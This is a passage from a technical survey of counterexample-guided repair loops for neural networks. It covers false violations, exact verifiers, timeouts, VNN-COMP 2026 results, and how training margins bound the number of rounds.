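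Tight enclosures take much longer to solve. For the easy range of ±0.65 metres, the solver took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, about 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Pulina and Tacchella therefore recommend starting with large boxes and shrinking them only as needed.

Refinement can be more selective if the false report shows which part of the approximation caused it. In the network from the first section, two neurons, a and b, both compute max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1. Let g = 1/4 + a − b. A solver that allows each neuron any value between its lower and upper straight-line bounds can return x = 0, a = 0 and b = 1/2, which gives g = −1/4. Running the network at x = 0 gives a = 0 and b = 0, so only the solver's value for b was wrong. If the solver treats b exactly and keeps the approximation for a, then a can never be below b, so the lower bound on g rises to 1/4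 and the proof is complete after refining one neuron.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) builds a solver on this principle. The solver starts with an empty set of neurons to treat exactly, and it checks each reported input by running the network. When a report is false, the solver adds neurons at which its answer was inconsistent to the set. A lemma guarantees that the refined problem excludes the false report. Since a ReLU network has finitely many neurons, this set can grow only finitely many times.

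Refinement doesn't have the same guarantee of ending when activations are smooth. For sigmoids and other S-shaped functions, *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) shows that a bound made of two line segments is always enough to exclude a given false report. But no finite number of line segments reproduces a curve exactly, so new false reports can keep appearing nearby. The method has an optional condition for stopping refinement early.

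Using the false point as a guide does not always save time, either. In *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) used one to estimate which neurons mattered most to the suspected violation. They ranked the neurons by combining this estimate with each neuron's approximation error, then treated the highest-ranked ones exactly and verified once more. On collision avoidance networks, this performed no better than their earlier algorithm, which did not use the false point.

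A repair loop can also refine its verification before it changes any weights. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this with DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier. When DeepPoly fails on a region, the method cuts the region in two and verifies each part separately. It keeps the original network for parts that DeepPoly can then prove, and modifies the network only for parts that it cannot split further and for which it has a counterexample. Across 587 tasks, the method succeeded 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset.

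The result is a collection of networks with a switch that selects one based on the input, so the guarantee applies to the whole collection. The published pseudocode also has no instruction for a part that is too small to split, remains unproved and has no counterexample. Refinement makes that case rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

### Using an exact verifier

An exact verifier reports no false violations. The clearest recent example is *Hyperlyve*, a November 2026 system that trains Lyapunov functions represented by ReLU networks. Its developers, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, say one of its advantages is that it keeps false counterexamples out of the training set.

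A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, and *Hyperlyve* enumerates these regions and checks them in parallel. On each region, the Lyapunov function is lowest at a corner, so evaluating the corners shows whether the function is positive. The function's slope is constant within a region, so the system's own equations are the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition, and branch and bound handles that part.

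The hardest test was a two-link robot arm with a neural network controller. *Hyperlyve* verified a valid Lyapunov function for it in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, Vibecheck, both reached the one-hour limit. For a function from late in training that had violations in only one region, *Hyperlyve* found a counterexample in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck timed out. In a loop with a time limit under 53 minutes, both tools would have left that network undecided.

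Vibecheck's speed advantage was smaller on easier systems. It verified a valid function for the three-dimensional Lorenz system in 8.4 seconds, compared with 11.7 for *Hyperlyve*. However, *Hyperlyve* returns a counterexample from every region that contains one. On an early Lorenz candidate, all three tools found their first counterexample in about two seconds, and *Hyperlyve* found another 220 in the next nine seconds.

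These experiments don't show how much false reports would have hurt. The comparisons measure speed and the number of counterexamples, but none includes a run of the same training loop with false points added. The better results could come from exactness, faster rounds or more counterexamples per round.

Exact verification also has limits. The completeness theorem assumes that branch and bound can run indefinitely, and the paper gives no worst-case bound on how long it takes. In practice, the verifier leaves out a tiny box around the resting state, extending 10⁻⁶ in each direction. One reinforcement learning network with eight inputs had 6.4 million regions, and just enumerating them took almost 16 minutes.

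### Training on false points anyway

The remaining option is to treat the false point as useful data. Pulina and Tacchella, whose repair loop is the earliest that Boetius and colleagues list, tried this with the robot arm. They reasoned that a false violation marks a weak spot, where the network would break the property if it were only as precise as its approximation.

In the first experiment, they took the spurious point that NeVer reported while checking the range of ±0.575 metres. They computed the arm's true position there with a simulator, added the point to the training data and trained a new network. For comparison, they trained ten networks with one random point added instead. They then repeated the procedure, starting from the enlarged dataset.

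| Added to the original 141 examples | Range that NeVer could verify (metres) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ±0.575 |
| First spurious point, true position | ±0.4 |
| One random point, true position (ten networks) | ±0.47 to ±0.6 |
| Two spurious points, true positions | ±0.355 |
| First spurious point and one random point (ten networks) | ±0.4 to ±0.56 |

In the first round, the spurious point led to a network with a tighter range than any of the ten random points did. In the second round, the new network's range was again tighter than any of the ten others, and close to the ±0.35 metres that the designers wanted.

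The first spurious point suggests why this worked. The network predicted 0.484 metres, but the true position was 0.17 metres. The prediction was inside the range under test, so the point did not violate that property. But the prediction was well outside the desired range of ±0.35 metres, and its error was 0.314 metres, compared with a typical error of about 0.024. NeVer's false report had led to a real error, and the simulator supplied the correct position.

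Most applications have no simulator to provide that answer. Pulina and Tacchella therefore also tested an automatic version, which labels each spurious point with the current network's own output and trains again while making the boxes smaller. This reduced the verified range from ±0.575 to ±0.45 metres. The improvement is harder to interpret because the paper reports no networks trained with random points for this version. The loop trains a new network in every round, so some of the gain may come from trying several networks. If training continued from the existing weights, the new example would start with an error of zero and have no effect.

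The network's own output can also be a bad label. At the first spurious point, training on it would have led the new network to predict 0.484 metres instead of 0.17. Such labels always satisfy the property being checked, because otherwise the violation would be real, but they can preserve large errors.

Retraining was also a poor substitute for refinement. With the boxes fixed at p = 0.5, the automatic version took 36 rounds and 59 seconds to verify ±0.45 metres, compared with 3 rounds and 3 seconds when it also refined them. The added points amounted to about a quarter of the original dataset, and Pulina and Tacchella warn of a high risk of overfitting. They also found cases where, after adding a single example and retraining, NeVer could no longer confirm a range it had previously proved.

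Whether training on a false point helps depends on the label or constraint attached to it. A correct label helps if the network is inaccurate there, even though it meets the property. Requiring only g ≥ 0 changes nothing, because the network already satisfies it. Requiring a stricter condition than the property changes a network that was already correct, which may or may not make a proof easier. It does in the one-parameter example, where raising θ from 1 to 1 + s makes J slightly worse, and the verifier then accepts the network.

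For monotonicity, the same kind of push can make the problem worse. Suppose the network computes f(t) = ct with c = 1, and the verifier bounds the two runs separately on k cells. It reports a false violation for two nearby inputs in the same cell. Retraining on this report as if it were real pushes their outputs further apart, which raises c to 2. The network is increasing both before and after retraining, but the verifier's bound falls from −1/k to −2/k. Each further push makes the network steeper than the data justify and moves the bound further from 0.

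## What do timeouts and unknown answers do to the loop?

A verifier that runs out of time usually returns only "unknown", so the loop has no input to store or retrain on. Even a false violation comes with an input, so the loop can run the network on it, start a falsifier nearby or tighten the verifier's approximation there.

The loop then stalls as it does on a false violation, because retraining returns the same θ and a deterministic verifier with the same time limit fails on it again. These rounds also take the maximum time for a verification round, because a timeout uses the whole limit.

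When a branch-and-bound verifier runs out of time, it has more information than its answer conveys: the pieces it has proved, the pieces still open, and bounds on g. Some of the responses below require access to that information.

### Why the last queries tend to be the hardest

Early in a repair, the network often has large violations, and the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one. In the last round, it has to rule out violations across the whole region, which can be much harder. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the main annual competition for these tools that show the difference. It covers 13 tools, including a deliberately basic one called SuperSimple, which runs a gradient-based attack, computes straight-line bounds without splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither settles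 the question.

On 200 queries about CIFAR-100 image classifiers, SuperSimple found 33 violations, as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN. But it proved none of the properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, both tools found 662 violations, but SuperSimple completed 161 proofs and α,β-CROWN completed 418. Hardware may explain part of the gap, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Some proofs are easy enough for both tools. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple completed 120 proofs and α,β-CROWN completed 121.

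Proofs get harder as the true minimum of g approaches 0. Suppose the verifier can bound 100,000 pieces before its time limit, and its bound on each piece is too low by the width of the piece, as in the interval example from the first section. If the network has one input between 0 and 1, the pieces can be 0.00001 wide, so the verifier can prove any property whose true minimum is at least 0.00001. If the network has five such inputs, 100,000 pieces allow only ten slices along each axis, so each piece is 0.1 wide and the true minimum must be at least 0.1.

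A time limit therefore has the same effect as extra slack. Real verifiers use better splitting strategies but have the same trade-off, and retraining tends to push the true minimum towards 0. Networks that almost satisfy the property are also difficult, because the remaining violations may occupy a tiny part of the region that a falsifier is unlikely to search.

This tendency has exceptions. When Wei and colleagues trained a network to predict how many rows a database query returns, the first verification took the longest. They attribute this to the network not yet being robust. After one more phase of training, with data sampled around the counterexamples, the network passed verification quickly.

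How hard a network is to verify also depends on more than the function it computes. One competition benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes networks harder to verify without changing the function they compute. It replaces ReLUs whose input always has the same sign with ones whose input can be positive or negative, which the verifier has to approximate or split. The true minimum of g stays the same, but the proof can need more pieces. Retraining can make a network easier or harder to verify, whether or not it changes the margin.

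### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) credits this result to a 2017 paper by Katz and others. This means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but a verifier that always finished quickly would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP, including many that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

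Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns such problems into verification queries. It starts with random 3-SAT formulas, each a long list of short conditions on true/false variables, and converts each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. A formula has a solution if some choice of values satisfies every condition. Each network input lies between 0 and 1 and represents one variable. The first output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is positive whenever any input is neither 0 nor 1. Some set of input values therefore gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 exactly when the formula has a solution.

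NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so individual queries may be easy. Four tools settled all 100 of these formulas, which had up to 100 variables.

Some stronger lower bounds, which said that certain problems need exponential time, assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so lower bounds for verification that rest on it are no longer supported. NP-completeness results don't depend on the hypothesis and still hold. It is still unknown whether every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, which is the P versus NP question.

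### How often current tools fail to decide

The competition's regular track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. The people who proposed each benchmark set its time limits. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 queries, or 94%, left 208 undecided and got one wrong. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679. Neither gave a wrong answer.

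The undecided queries were concentrated in a few benchmarks. The first seven rows below account for all but three of α,β-CROWN's undecided queries. The last three rows are benchmarks whose networks are more like those that repair loops usually handle.

| Benchmark | Queries | Average limit (seconds) | Undecided: α,β-CROWN | Undecided: Vibecheck | Undecided: PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 100 | 77 | 89 | 130 |
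| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 100 | 40 | 42 | 81 |
| CORA (small images) | 180 | 30 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 100 | 23 | 22 | 90 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 360 | 22 | 27 | 44 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 | 9 | 23 | 44 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | 72 | 300 | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer systems | 194 | 110 | 0 | 10 | 31 |
| Lyapunov functions | 80 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

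At most 131 queries, about 4%, went unsolved by every tool. This count relies on results from a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries. No other tool reported proofs for more than 123 of them. The rules treat a reported proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so nobody has confirmed ACT's answers independently. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. Without ACT's vision transformer results, the maximum number of unsolved queries rises to 208.

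Longer time limits do not eliminate timeouts. The benchmark on certified training is built from six image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, the verifier α,β-CROWN was run on 60,000 queries about these networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and 2,994 timed out. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. At 1,000 seconds each, the timed-out runs add up to about 35 days of computing.

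The last three rows are more encouraging for a repair loop. The networks are mostly small or have few inputs, and α,β-CROWN decided every query. However, the choice of verifier matters a great deal. On the Lyapunov benchmark, the property held in 68 of the 80 queries. PyRAT proved none of these, so a loop that relied on it would have received "unknown" for all 68.

### More time, or less time on hopeless runs

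The simplest response to a timeout is to raise the time limit. In the five-input calculation above, halving the smallest provable margin takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many pieces, so doubling the time reduces that margin by only 13%. More time is worthwhile when the verifier was nearly finished, but an "unknown" result does not show whether it was.

Kaulen and colleagues try to predict timeouts while the verifier is running. At regular checkpoints, a classifier estimates whether the run will finish within its time limit, using measurements that are quick to compute. Some describe the query, such as the first lower bound, the closest an attack came to a violation, and the number of ReLUs whose input can have either sign. Others describe progress, such as the current bounds and the fraction of branches already proved. If the classifier is confident enough that the run will time out, the method stops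 the run and returns "unknown".

Early stopping cut total running time by 64% on average across several verifiers and benchmarks, and the verifiers settled a comparable number of queries. Such large savings are possible because undecided queries can take up most of the running time. Without early stopping, α,β-CROWN took 1.5 GPU hours on a benchmark of 929 queries, leaving 11 undecided, and almost 52 GPU hours on another of 500 queries, leaving 307 undecided.

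Predicting timeouts lets a repair loop stop hopeless runs early, but a stopped run still gives retraining no counterexample, so prediction saves time without ending a stall. It helps most when the property consists of many separate queries, because the loop can move on to one that may produce a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues train their classifiers on queries about a given network, after running the verifier on each training query for up to the full time limit. Repair changes the network in every round, so the classifier may become less accurate.

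Wei and colleagues save time by first checking the parts of the specification that failed last time. Their verifier rechecks the parts it had already proved only after the network passes the others.

### Splitting the region between rounds

A loop can also divide the region itself and verify each part separately. ProRepair, the system described in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does this with a fast incomplete verifier.

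In each round, ProRepair computes linear bounds for every part and picks the input where the bounds suggest the worst violation. It runs the network on that input and keeps it for retraining only if the violation is real. It then halves every unproved part along the input variable with the highest score, which is the width of the variable's range multiplied by its estimated effect on the output. If a round finds no real counterexamples, the network stays the same, but the next round checks the undecided parts in smaller pieces.

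ProRepair keeps the partition from one round to the next but not the proofs. Retraining changes the weights, which can introduce violations in parts the verifier had already proved, so each round recomputes the bounds for every part. Dong and colleagues' method, from the previous section, avoids this by keeping the original network on proved parts, but it produces a collection of networks instead of one.

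ProRepair limits the number of parts instead of the time, and reports failure when it exceeds 10,000 parts. If no part ever passes, the number doubles every round and ProRepair reaches the limit in 14 rounds, which allows very few cuts for a region with many inputs. In tests on CIFAR-10 images, ProRepair repaired all 50 networks when 20 inputs could vary, but 41 of 50 when 140 or 160 could. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that in a few of these cases, splitting may continue without the network ever passing verification. Other factors also matter. On handwritten digits, with all 784 pixels allowed to vary by a very small amount, 49 of 50 repairs succeeded.

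ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks that violated a safety property, each in under 21 seconds. It also called a complete verifier when the number of parts reached 100 and again each time that number doubled. Twenty-four repairs ended with 101 to 142 parts, five with 202 to 268, and three with 413 to 445. These counts cluster just above 100, 200 and 400, which suggests that the complete verifier finished most of the proofs and that splitting alone would have taken longer.

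The choice of cut also matters. When ProRepair always halved the widest range, it repaired 34 of the 36 networks and needed more than twice as many steps on average.

### Reusing the previous search

If the network has not changed since a timeout, every piece the verifier proved is still proved. A verifier that saves its list of open pieces can carry on from there, so two one-hour runs achieve as much as one two-hour run, whereas starting from the beginning wastes the first hour.

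After retraining, the verifier can reuse only the splits. In the two-neuron example with a constant of 1/100, the interval verifier divides the right half of the region into 128 pieces. It computes 255 bounds to do this, 127 of which are too loose and lead to another split. If retraining has changed the network only slightly, the next run can start with the 128 final pieces and skip the 127 bounds that were too loose, which saves about half the work. It still has to bound all 128 pieces and split some of them further if the new network has a smaller margin.

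Researchers call this incremental verification. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the earlier search to decide which pieces are most likely to contain a counterexample, and check those first. This can shorten a round that ends in a real violation. The order doesn't change the total work in the final round, because there is no violation to find and the verifier has to check every piece.

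### Looking for a violation first

A falsifier avoids a slow verification run whenever it finds a violation quickly. Wei and colleagues use an even simpler check, which they call early rejection. Before each verification, their loop runs the new network on counterexamples from earlier rounds and sends it back to training if it fails.

The experiments covered five applications, with a limit of 600 seconds for the whole loop. The hardest was a Bloom filter, a compact test of whether an item belongs to a stored set. The plain loop did not finish within the limit. Sampling extra training data around the counterexamples cut the time to 521 seconds, and adding early rejection cut it to 474. On the other four applications, early rejection made little difference because verification was already fast.

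These checks work only while the network still has violations that are easy to find. The competition's SoundnessBench benchmark contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where gradient-based attacks are likely to miss them. SuperSimple's attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Retraining on a falsifier's counterexamples can also leave only violations that are hard to find, because it removes exactly those the falsifier can find.

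### Retraining without a counterexample

When no method finds a violation, the loop can still change the network, since a new one may be easier to verify. Further training from the same weights may achieve nothing because the loss is already at a minimum. The alternatives are to start again from random weights, to require a margin at the stored points, or to train against the verifier's own bounds. Later sections cover the last two, neither of which is certain to help. When Wei and colleagues replaced added counterexamples with a penalty based on the verifier's bounds, training a database index had not finished after 24 hours, while the original loop took four hours.

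*Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, by Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, shows how much verification time can vary when the loop starts from new random weights in every round. They trained small networks to rate how appropriate eight actions would be for a household robot. One property required the network to rate mopping the floor as the least appropriate action whenever a child was within 0.6 metres. Gurobi, a general-purpose constraint solver, searched for up to 50 counterexamples per round. For each one, the loop computed the smallest change to the outputs that would satisfy the property, then added the corrected example and random variations of it to the training data.

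Three of the runs used this property and networks with ten hidden layers of ten neurons, and differed only in their learning rate and random weights. Verification took an average of about 1 second per round in one run, 2 seconds in another and 141 seconds in the third. In the slowest run, verification took 5,772 of the 8,863 seconds. A new starting point might therefore turn a query that is too hard to verify into an easy one, or the reverse. It also discards the previous search's progress.

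The loop of Zavatteri and colleagues has no branch for an undecided query. The solver either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists, and the paper mentions no time limit for it. All 30 runs finished, so the missing branch was never needed. The longest run took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, of which verification took 91 seconds. With larger networks, a single hard query could stall such a loop indefinitely.

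Zavatteri and colleagues accept that their loop may in principle run forever, but argue from learning theory that it ends with high probability. Their argument has a gap because the theory they cite shows that enough training data makes errors rare on average, whereas the property has to hold at every input.

### Counting a timeout as a success or a violation

A loop with a deadline may have to handle a network it could not verify. If it counts the timeout as a success, the network comes with no guarantee. The loop has established only that g was at least 0 at the inputs it tried, which a falsifier could have done without a verifier.

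If the loop counts the timeout as a violation, every network it accepts is still proved correct, but it may reject correct ones. In the one-parameter example, a verifier with positive slack never proves the network at θ = 1. A loop that discards every unproved network would discard that network, the best solution, and could return a worse one or none.

PyRAT's competition results show that counting undecided queries as successes, or counting them as violations, can be wrong almost every time. On SoundnessBench, PyRAT left 39 of 60 queries undecided, and other tools' results show that at least 38 of these had a real violation. On the Lyapunov benchmark, PyRAT left 72 queries undecided, and the property held in 68 of them. SoundnessBench is an extreme case because its designers hid the violations on purpose.

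Counting undecided regions as violations does less harm if the property tolerates some errors. Wei and colleagues required their Bloom filter to give false positives for at most 2.5% of the input space. Their verifier splits the space into boxes and adds the volume of any box still unproved at a minimum size to the total unsafe space. It rejects the network once that total exceeds the permitted share. A network can therefore pass with a valid guarantee when 2% of the space is undecided, but it fails at 3% even if none of the undecided boxes contains an error.

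Researchers can also report undecided cases separately. For the classifier with the highest timeout rate in the certified training study, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 60.28% of the test images and timed out on 14.33%. The true share of robust images is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%. Counting the timeouts as violations would give the lower figure, and counting them as successes would give the higher one, which the verifier did not prove.

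## Does demanding a margin during retraining make the loop end?

Demanding a margin makes the loop end if the region of inputs is bounded, retraining always reaches the margin, and there is a limit on how steep the network can become. A training margin is a positive number ε such that retraining must reach g ≥ ε at every stored point, although the property requires only g ≥ 0. The verifier still checks the original property, so a finished loop gives the full guarantee. This assumes for now that the verifier returns only proofs and real counterexamples, since a verifier that over-approximates may need a larger margin.

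In the one-parameter example, where g(θ, x) = θ − x and the solution is θ = 1, an early-exit verifier could keep the loop running forever by returning points that approach 1/2. With a margin of 0.1, retraining must choose θ ≥ x + 0.1 after each counterexample x. Since x was larger than the old θ, every counterexample raises θ by more than 0.1. Whichever points the verifier chooses, θ is at least 1 after at most ten counterexamples, and the next check gives a proof. No stored point exceeds 1, so the final θ lies between 1 and 1.1.

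Ten counterexamples is the worst case for a margin of 0.1. The sequence in the proof by Boetius and colleagues starts with x = 1/6, which now leads to θ ≈ 0.267, so its next point, 1/4, is no longer a counterexample. In that case, their proof has the verifier return x = 1, and the loop ends at θ = 1.1 after two counterexamples. If the verifier instead chose uniformly at random between θ and 1, the loop would need about three on average. With a margin of 0.0001, the worst case rises to 10,000 counterexamples, but the loop with the random verifier would still need only about ten on average.

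A margin also helps when the verifier always finds the worst violation. In the example with g(θ, x) = |x − θ| + 1 − θ, the property holds for θ ≤ 1, and without a margin θ kept halving its distance to 1 but never reached it. With a margin of 0.1, θ halves its distance to 0.9 instead, so it eventually passes 1. It takes the values 2, 1.45, 1.175, 1.0375 and about 0.969, where the loop ends.

The loop still runs forever in the example with an unbounded region. After each counterexample x, retraining returns x + 1.1 instead of x + 1, and the verifier can always find a larger x.

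### What the margin costs

With a margin, a loop that ends may no longer return the best network that meets the property, even if retraining is exact. The returned network's J is at most that of the best network with a margin of ε everywhere, because the latter also satisfies every stored constraint. In the one-parameter example, J ends up between 1 and 1.1 instead of at 1.

The loop can also fail when a solution exists. Suppose a limit on the size of the weights keeps θ at or below 1.05. Once the loop has stored a point above 0.95, no permitted θ leaves a margin of 0.1 there. Retraining then cannot meet the margin, and the loop reports failure even though θ = 1 satisfies the property.

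Whether this happens depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns. If the last one is x = 0.9, retraining returns θ = 1 and the verifier proves the property. An optimal verifier would return x = 1 in the first round, and the loop would fail immediately. Requiring a margin of 0.05 would avoid the failure, because θ = 1.05 leaves a margin of exactly 0.05 at x = 1.

If a monotonicity constraint pairs an input with itself, the two outputs are equal, so the pair cannot satisfy a positive margin. The loop must keep such pairs out of its stored constraints or use a different satisfaction function, such as one based on the gradient.

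### A bound on the number of rounds

The same argument works for networks with many inputs. Suppose g is L-Lipschitz in x, so moving the input by a distance r changes g by at most Lr. Suppose also that the same L holds for every θ that retraining may return, and that retraining always makes g at least ε at every stored point.

Let x be a new counterexample and y any stored point. Then g(θ, y) ≥ ε and g(θ, x) < 0, so the two values differ by more than ε, and x must be more than ε/L away from y. Every new counterexample is therefore more than ε/L away from all earlier ones, and a bounded region can contain only finitely many such points.

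To count them, let each of d inputs range from 0 to 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any one input. Cut each axis into ⌊L/ε⌋ + 1 equal parts, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each part is shorter than ε/L, so no two counterexamples can lie in the same cell. The loop therefore finds at most

(⌊L/ε⌋ + 1)^d

counterexamples, and one more check completes the proof. In the one-parameter example, L = 1 and ε = 0.1 give 11, one more than the true worst case. With more inputs, the bound grows very quickly:

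| Margin ε | One-parameter example, worst case | Bound for d = 5 and L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 10²⁵ |

At one round per second, 10¹⁰ rounds would take more than 300 years.

Under the same assumptions, the loop wouldn't need a verifier. With L = 10, if g is at least 0.1 at the centre of every cell of width 0.02, it is at least 0 everywhere. That takes 50⁵ (about 310 million) fixed constraints, fewer than the 10¹⁰ counterexamples the bound allows. The bound proves that the loop ends, but the loop is only worth running if it needs far fewer rounds than the bound allows.

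The loop may need fewer counterexamples because violations are often large. If g is −v at the new counterexample, its distance to every stored point is at least (ε + v)/L. For L = 10 and ε = 0.1, a violation of 0.9 increases the guaranteed distance from 0.01 to 0.1. Without a margin, the guaranteed distance is only v/L, which approaches zero if the violations do. That is how the run with g(θ, x) = |x − θ| + 1 − θ could go on forever. A tolerance in the verifier would also keep the distance from shrinking to zero, but it would weaken the verifier's guarantee.

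### Retraining can miss the margin

The bound assumes that retraining always reaches the margin, but gradient training may not. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty of μ · max(0, −g) to the training loss for each stored counterexample. Each weight μ starts at 1. If the network still violates the specification at a counterexample after training, the loop doubles that counterexample's μ and trains again.

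The one-parameter example shows why the weight μ matters. With x = 1 stored, training minimises |θ| + μ · max(0, 1 − θ). If μ is below 1, the minimum is at θ = 0 and the violation remains. If μ is above 1, the minimum is at θ = 1. Demanding a margin of 0.1 replaces 1 − θ with 1.1 − θ, which moves the minimum for μ above 1 to θ = 1.1.

The published pseudocode sets no limit on the number of doublings, so if no network satisfies all the stored constraints, or if training cannot find one, a single round never ends. The pseudocode also stops retraining as soon as the network meets the property at the stored points, without requiring a margin, so the bound does not cover it. The bound can still hold when retraining falls short of its target margin. If retraining aims for a margin of 0.1 and always reaches at least 0.05, the bound applies with ε = 0.05.

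In 2023 experiments by Boetius and colleagues, retraining sometimes removed the counterexamples found by one tool but not those found by another. As a result, the success rate for the particle-collision and database networks varied by up to four percentage points depending on which verifier or falsifier was used.

A similar problem arises in loops that retrain on corrected examples. Zavatteri and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 10 at x = −3, where the property allows at most 0. Their method makes the smallest correction that satisfies the property, so it adds a training example with the output 0, exactly on the boundary. A network trained to minimise squared error will usually miss its targets slightly, and any output above 0 at x = −3 violates the property again. A target of −0.1 would allow for an error of up to 0.1, but squared-error training doesn't guarantee an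 error that small.

### Retraining can make the network steeper

The bound also assumes that L is the same in every round, but retraining changes the network's weights and can therefore change its steepness. Retraining could raise g at a stored point by bending the network sharply there, which would leave violations close by. Suppose L starts at 10 and doubles every round. A margin of 0.1 then guarantees distances of only 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, and infinitely many counterexamples could fit into an interval of length 0.03.

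Limiting the weights prevents this. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, and a layer multiplies the largest difference by at most the largest sum of absolute weights leading into one neuron. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so if its weights are between −1 and 1, changing each input by at most r changes each score by at most 5 × 50⁶ × r, or about 8 × 10¹⁰ × r.

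So for any ReLU network with limited weights and a bounded region, a loop with a margin must end, provided that retraining always either reaches the margin or correctly reports that no permitted weights can. This guarantee has little practical value. For a property that compares two ACAS Xu scores, this L and a margin of 0.1 give a bound of about 10⁶¹ rounds. It is still unknown whether the loop must end when there is no margin and the weights are unlimited.

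Trained networks are usually much less steep than this worst case, but some are steep enough to matter. In *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025) studied a neural network that balances an inverted pendulum. The network reacts so quickly that their Lipschitz bounds for the controlled system were around 10⁴, compared with 10 to 100 for their other systems. These bounds describe the system's motion rather than g, but if g had two inputs and an L of 10⁴, a margin of 0.1 would give a bound of 10¹⁰ rounds.

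It is unclear how often repair makes networks steeper. Neither Bauer-Marquart and colleagues nor Boetius and colleagues report Lipschitz constants before and after retraining.

### Counting parameters instead of inputs

A margin can also limit the number of rounds through its effect on the parameters. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2015) proved this for a loop that designs controllers in *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties*. Their controllers switch a system between a few modes, such as pushing a cart left or right, and must bring it to a goal while keeping it in a safe region. The certificate is a polynomial that at least one mode can always decrease until the system reaches the goal. Its coefficients, c, must each lie within fixed limits.

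With the sign convention used here, a valid certificate must satisfy g(c, x) > 0 at every state x. Retraining requires g(c, x) > ε at the stored states.

Suppose a candidate c fails at x, so g(c, x) ≤ 0. Every remaining candidate must have g above ε at x. If moving the coefficients by a distance r changes g by at most Mr, every remaining candidate is more than ε/M away from c. Each counterexample therefore removes a ball of candidates around c, and by the theorem these balls all have at least some fixed radius. The coefficients lie in a bounded set, which can contain only finitely many failed candidates this far apart, so the loop must end with a valid certificate or with no candidates left.

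In the one-parameter example, M = 1, so each counterexample rules out every θ within 0.1 of the one that failed. The worst case is again ten.

This version gives a much larger bound for neural networks because the exponent is the number of parameters. The polynomial in the paper's pendulum example has three coefficients, but an ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases. The bound based on inputs has an exponent of only 5 for that network.

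The theorem did not make the method practical, even with a few coefficients. In the first version of the loop, successive candidates and counterexamples were nearly the same, so it needed too many counterexamples and failed on most benchmarks. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan then had the verifier look for large violations first and accept smaller ones only when it found no large ones. They also recommend starting with some stored points.

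The improved loop solved 17 of 20 benchmarks according to the results table, although the number in the text is 18. The successful runs took between 1 and 36 rounds. The three failures in the table reached the one-hour limit with at most four rounds recorded. A bound on the number of rounds doesn't prevent these timeouts, because it doesn't limit how long each verification takes. In one successful run with six state variables, verification took 2,994 of the 2,996 seconds.

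### What running out of candidates proves

If no candidates remain, every permitted choice of coefficients misses the margin ε at one or more stored states, so no permitted candidate has that margin everywhere. There may still be a valid certificate with a smaller margin, with coefficients outside the limits, or with a different form, such as a polynomial of higher degree. In the example with θ ≤ 1.05, the loop correctly finds that no permitted θ leaves a margin of 0.1 at x = 1, but θ = 1 is still a solution.

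Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan suggest halving ε and searching again. Suppose some permitted candidate has a margin of 0.03 everywhere. A loop that starts with ε = 0.1 may run out of candidates at 0.1 and 0.05. At ε = 0.025, that candidate satisfies every stored constraint, so the candidates cannot run out and the loop must find a valid certificate.

With an exact verifier, halving the required margin would eventually succeed whenever a permitted certificate exists. The conditions are strict inequalities on closed, bounded regions, so every valid certificate satisfies them with some positive margin.

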